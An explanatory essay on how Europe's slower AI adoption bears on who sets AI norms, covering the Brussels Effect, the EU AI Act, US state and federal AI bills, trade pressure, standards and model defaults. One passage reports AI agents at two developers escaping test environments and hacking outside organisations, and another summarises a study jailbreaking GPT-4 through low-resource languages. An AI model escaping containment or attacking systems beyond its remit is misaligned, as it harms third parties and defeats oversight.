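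The EU decided what companies owed to people in Europe and supplied the text for many other countries' laws. American companies decided how advertising, browsers and social networks worked for everyone until a law required a change. Europe's failure to get more out of computers after 1995 did not stop it from writing laws, but because it lacked large technology companies, it had few products in which to set the defaults.

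### What slow growth does to the Brussels Effect

In the photo-sharing example, European profits would have to fall by nine tenths before the company left. Slow growth does not come close to causing such a fall, because the market is still growing. If Europe's output grows 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than America's, which is the average gap in productivity growth since 1995, its market shrinks by about 11% relative to the American one in ten years. Britain's departure shrank the EU's market more abruptly. In *How the European Union Rules the World*, an interview with Global Finance, Bradford described that market as over 500 million relatively wealthy consumers, and about 450 million people live there now.

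Slow European growth should lead companies to stop applying European rules worldwide, and to offer a separate European version instead, long before it leads them to leave Europe. As the number of customers outside Europe grows, extending the rules to them costs more, while the cost of a separate European version may hardly change.

Productivity also affects the capacity to regulate through its effect on income. Bradford argues that this capacity depends more on GDP per head than on total GDP, because richer consumers care more about strict protection. She therefore expects a Chinese equivalent of the Brussels Effect to take a long time to emerge. Europe's GDP per head is still high, although it is lower relative to America's than in 1995.

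The EU's political will to regulate could weaken before its market size does. Kommerskollegium's *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, finds that the law has influenced privacy standards worldwide but has reduced the EU's trade and productivity. It recommends revising the law, partly because the EU's share of the world economy is declining. The European Commission has since proposed significant reforms. If they are adopted, other countries would have a looser law to copy, even if Europe's market were as large as before.

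### Ding's rival view

According to a Cato Institute review, Bradford meant her 2020 book as a counterpoint to the story of European economic decline. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives reasons to take the decline more seriously. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses throughout the economy. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises his argument that countries rise more by spreading such a technology across many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding applies this to Britain's Industrial Revolution. Cotton textiles grew fastest, but he attributes Britain's lead over the Netherlands and France to the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation across the economy.

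The American lead after 1995 fits this account well, since so much of it came from shops, banks and offices that used computers. Ding's argument is about economic power, so any prediction about rule-making is an inference from it. If influence over rules follows economic power, it should pass to the countries that use a technology most widely, but only after decades, as their economies outgrow the others. Europe's influence over data law would then depend on wealth it had built before computers, and would fade as that advantage shrank.

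The GDPR's spread is weak evidence against this prediction, partly because three decades may be too short for such a decline to show. Bradford argues that the stricter of two equally powerful regulators prevails, but Europe's data protection rules spread largely because the United States never offered a rival law. A strict American privacy law that conflicted with the GDPR would be a harder test. If other governments then copied the American law, wide use of the technology would look like the better predictor of who writes the rules, and if they kept copying the GDPR, market size and strictness would.

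## Who sets the norms for AI, and would a lasting gap change that?

The United States never had a privacy law that could compete with Europe's, but American states have begun to write AI rules for the same companies that the EU's AI Act covers, and Congress is debating a national AI law.

Norms for AI include laws, technical standards and defaults. Technical standards are detailed specifications, for example of how to test a system or record its errors. Expert committees write them, and firms usually follow them voluntarily. Defaults are what an AI product does unless someone changes it, and they become habits in the workplaces that use the product. At the end of 2026, the EU has the strongest law in force, but most of the standards it relies on do not exist yet, and American companies set most of the defaults.

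### Laws for developers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, and to fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. During the summer, AI agents got out of test environments at both companies. OpenAI's hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's hacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and is still assessing their replies.

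The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. If the lawyers are right, the Act governs what companies sell in Europe but not what happens in their laboratories.

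Who sets the norms matters outside Europe too, because a developer cannot easily test one model to two standards. It can withhold a feature from Europeans, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that read images. But training a separate European model would cost far more than applying European rules to a single model. If a second model cost €500 million to train and the risk assessments cost €20 million (both figures are invented), the developer would do the assessments once and sell the same model everywhere.

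The AI Act's duties on developers should therefore spread abroad more easily than the GDPR's rights for users, which companies could limit to Europeans. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing does not show that a company changed its practices, and some signatories already had similar policies.

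The American state laws cover many of the same topics. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
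| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU could fine a developer with yearly sales of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. The California and New York laws also let each developer write its own safety framework, and mainly require it to publish the framework and report incidents. To that extent, the two states give legal force to norms that developers have set for themselves.

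### The contest in Washington

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

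Senators were negotiating a stronger version in September. The draft would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. This draft too would override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

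AI companies are also trying to write the law. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override state laws.

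Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that Democratic control could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill.

A US federal law could regulate AI research more directly than the EU's AI Act can, because American developers, their staff and most of their computers are in the United States. The EU's power over these developers comes from their European customers, so it is weakest before a product goes on sale. If Congress passed a strict law, other governments would for the first time have an American law to copy, and they might prefer it to the AI Act because it would apply where the models are made.

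### Tariffs and export policy

So far Washington has put more effort into loosening European rules than into writing its own. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States could lower its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU softened its digital rules (Corlin, 2025, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*). Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, 2025, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*).

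The American complaints mostly concern the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and customers, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content. In April 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told the Americans that he was ready to talk but could concede nothing on legislation, according to Euronews (2026). In July the Commission fined Google nearly $1 billion. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, protested in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). A day later Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices, as CBS News reported in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The United States renewed its tariff warning in October, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quotes.

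Some Americans want more pressure on Europe because its rules spread. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the Digital Markets Act matters partly because other countries are copying it. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* cites South Korea's version as a recent example.

The United States also promotes its technology abroad. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers whole packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications. Federal agencies help with finance and diplomacy. A government that buys such a package also gets its defaults, such as which requests the model refuses, where the records are kept and which language works best.

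China's proposed export controls would leave open the route by which its models spread fastest. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely.

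### Standards and pledges

In May 2023 the European Commission gave Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, until April 2025 to write the standards that the AI Act's high-risk rules rely on. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, one standard had appeared, on quality management by providers of AI systems.

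The Commission has not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

International bodies moved faster because their standards have less legal weight. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, and a company in any country can be certified under it. Certification shows that a company has a process for handling risks but does not establish that a given product is safe. The American government's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is also voluntary, and many companies outside the United States use it.

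A lasting gap in AI use could affect standards, because the committees that write them need people who know how AI fails in practice. Employers usually pay for the experts they send. If most of the hospitals and banks with long experience of AI agents are American, their staff and suppliers will have more to contribute, even in European committees. But EU law would limit this influence inside Europe, because the EU can choose which standards to make official.

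Pledges require even less of companies than standards do. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts could still be useful, because a security team at one company needs to know quickly what an AI agent did at another.

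### What a model does by default

Developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Both separate rules that no customer can change, such as a refusal to help build biological weapons, from defaults that apply until someone changes them. A business that builds a product on the model can change some defaults, and the person using the product can change others. If a Spanish bank builds an adviser on an American model, it can tell the adviser to discuss only mortgages and to address customers formally. But the bank probably won't think to specify how the adviser should treat a customer who seems distressed, so the developer's default applies.

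Downloading a model gives a company more control, because the company can retrain it. China requires generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on such subjects, and published the retrained model.

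American firms now widely use downloadable Chinese AI models. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The firms chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs call this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

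The model's political defaults may matter little to an airline or a delivery company, which would seldom ask it about Tiananmen. But these firms have given up a developer that watches for misuse and updates the model, so each firm sets more of its own norms. Even the country that makes the best models does not fully control which models its companies use.

### Whose values and languages?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with those of real respondents. The difference between the models' answers and those of American demographic groups was about as large as the difference between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained on people's ratings of their answers leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans.

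*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. When the researchers told the later models to answer like someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71–81% of countries.

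Companies have since replaced all of these models, and a model's survey answers are weak evidence of how it would draft a dismissal letter. Still, the pattern suggests that American defaults are less foreign to Swedish or Dutch users than Europe's small share of the AI industry would imply. People in Jordan or Zimbabwe have more to lose from defaults they did not help set.

Language makes a more measurable difference. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and many companies charge by the token. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. People using a language that needs more tokens pay more and wait longer for the same answer.

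Safety rules can also fail in languages with little training text. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into such languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Newer models handle more languages, but developers have the strongest reason to improve performance in the languages of paying customers, so a region that uses little AI may continue to get lower-quality AI.

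### If management is the cause

If American firms lead because their managers encourage staff to use AI, looser European rules will not close the gap, and strict rules will do little to slow Europe's growth. Neither side's policy would then address the main problem. Sadun notes that the AI Act aims to reduce risk rather than increase adoption, while the American plan promotes adoption, but mostly by removing regulatory barriers.

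Recent events are consistent with this view. AI use among German and Finnish firms grew quickly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the AI Act's high-risk rules were still due to apply in August 2026. This growth is not conclusive, because the Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 and firms may have expected it. The EU has since postponed the rules for recruitment, which should provide better evidence. If European firms catch up with American ones in using AI for hiring but not for marketing, which the high-risk rules mostly do not cover, the rules were holding them back. If they lag equally in both, management is the likelier cause.

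### If regulation is the cause

If rules cause the gap, Europe's norms slow its growth, and the pressure to loosen them should rise as the losses grow. Under the IMF economists' assumptions, the AI Act lowers European output by about 0.17% after five years, or roughly €30 billion a year in an economy of about €18 trillion.

The EU has partly retreated. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package that would amend data protection law, cookie rules and the AI Act. Its backers promise savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That total is about a sixth of the estimated yearly loss from the AI Act alone, so if regulation is the main cause of the gap, the package is much too small to close it.

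The EU has already adopted the package's changes to the AI Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postpone deadlines. Raposo, a law professor, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Parliament presented the changes as simplification that kept the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

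The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which affect European banks, employers and manufacturers, but its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. Most of those developers are American, so the direct cost of the general-purpose rules falls largely outside Europe. Europe can therefore set norms for the most powerful models at fairly low cost to itself, as long as developers don't respond by launching products there later or charging more for them.

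American pressure does not seem to have decided which laws the EU changed. Washington complained most about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and the Commission refused to reopen either. It was more willing to change the AI Act, where the standards were late and European firms were also complaining. Eunews (2025) described the package as a wink at American multinationals, and the package did appear only days before Lutnick's visit to Brussels. But if tariffs had been the main reason, the EU would probably have offered what the Americans were asking for. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which relays a Politico report, says that by November 2026 some European leaders were considering a new tax on digital companies despite the risk of a fight with Trump.

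### If employment law is the cause

If the high cost of dismissing workers explains the gap, AI regulation is mostly irrelevant, and the dispute would be about whom firms may dismiss, whom they must inform and who gets a say when they reorganise around AI. Governments would face pressure to make dismissal cheaper, perhaps for high earners first, and unions would ask for more control over AI in return.

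There are early signs of such bargaining. In Germany, more companies are signing agreements on AI with their works councils. In California, where employers can dismiss most workers easily, the legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped them from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. No European government has yet changed its dismissal law mainly because of AI, so this prediction remains largely untested.

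Norms about AI at work would also spread less easily than norms about models, because a developer sells one model worldwide while a works council agreement in Stuttgart covers only the people employed there. Companies could carry such practices abroad, as American multinationals did with their people management in Britain, but they would have little legal reason to. Europe could end up with rules for AI at work that hardly anyone else follows.

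### Can a region that only buys AI influence it?

A customer's influence depends on how much it spends and whether it could go elsewhere. The EU has about 200 million workers and the United States about 160 million. If both used AI equally and suppliers charged by use, a company that earned $40 billion from American workplaces would earn $50 billion from European ones. If European workers used AI for a third as many hours as Americans, as those in Germany, France and Italy roughly do now, it would earn about $17 billion from Europe. The company would still comply with European law to keep that income, so even a lasting gap in use would not deprive the EU of its legal power. But the company would have more reason to design its products for American offices first and adapt them for Europe later.

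Heavy use alone is not enough to set norms either. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest shares of people using AI in Microsoft's ranking, but both are small markets that a developer could leave without losing much. Singapore has instead gained some influence by publishing practical guidance on governing AI before most countries did. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations followed that guidance closely in its own 2024 guide.

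Europeans could also pay for their own models. In polling that Encompass published, 47% of people across 24 countries would support building a European AI even if it performed less well, and 31% would not. In three EU countries, 22% were uncomfortable using American models and 17% were comfortable. For Chinese models, 33% were uncomfortable and 9% were comfortable.

If 32% of European workers used AI and a weaker model saved them 5% of their hours instead of 6%, output per hour would be about 0.3% lower, nearly twice the IMF-based estimate for the AI Act. Europe would probably lose less productivity by adapting a downloadable American or Chinese model to its languages and rules, but it would then depend on foreign developers to keep releasing good ones.

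### Where this leaves poorer countries

Most low-income countries have neither a market large enough to impose rules on AI companies nor companies of their own to write the defaults for AI products. Nigerians use Claude so little that Anthropic would lose almost nothing by ignoring a Nigerian law. Many of these countries could copy the AI Act, as they copied the GDPR, but Egypt's experience shows that a law has little effect without a regulator to apply it.

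Competition between the United States and China gives countries that import AI some choice. American export packages offer complete systems with support, while Chinese downloadable models cost less and can be retrained by local engineers in Hausa or Amharic. But a country that has to rent the computers that run these models from an American or Chinese company still depends on a foreign supplier, for computing instead of for the model.

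Brazil, a middle-income country, has had more success. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Meta suspended its generative AI tools there. Within two months the company agreed to tell users about the training and let them object, and the authority lifted the ban. Brazil's law followed the GDPR, but the country also had a working regulator and many users Meta would not want to lose. Smaller countries would need to act together to have the same influence, for instance by recognising one another's rules or jointly buying AI for their public services.
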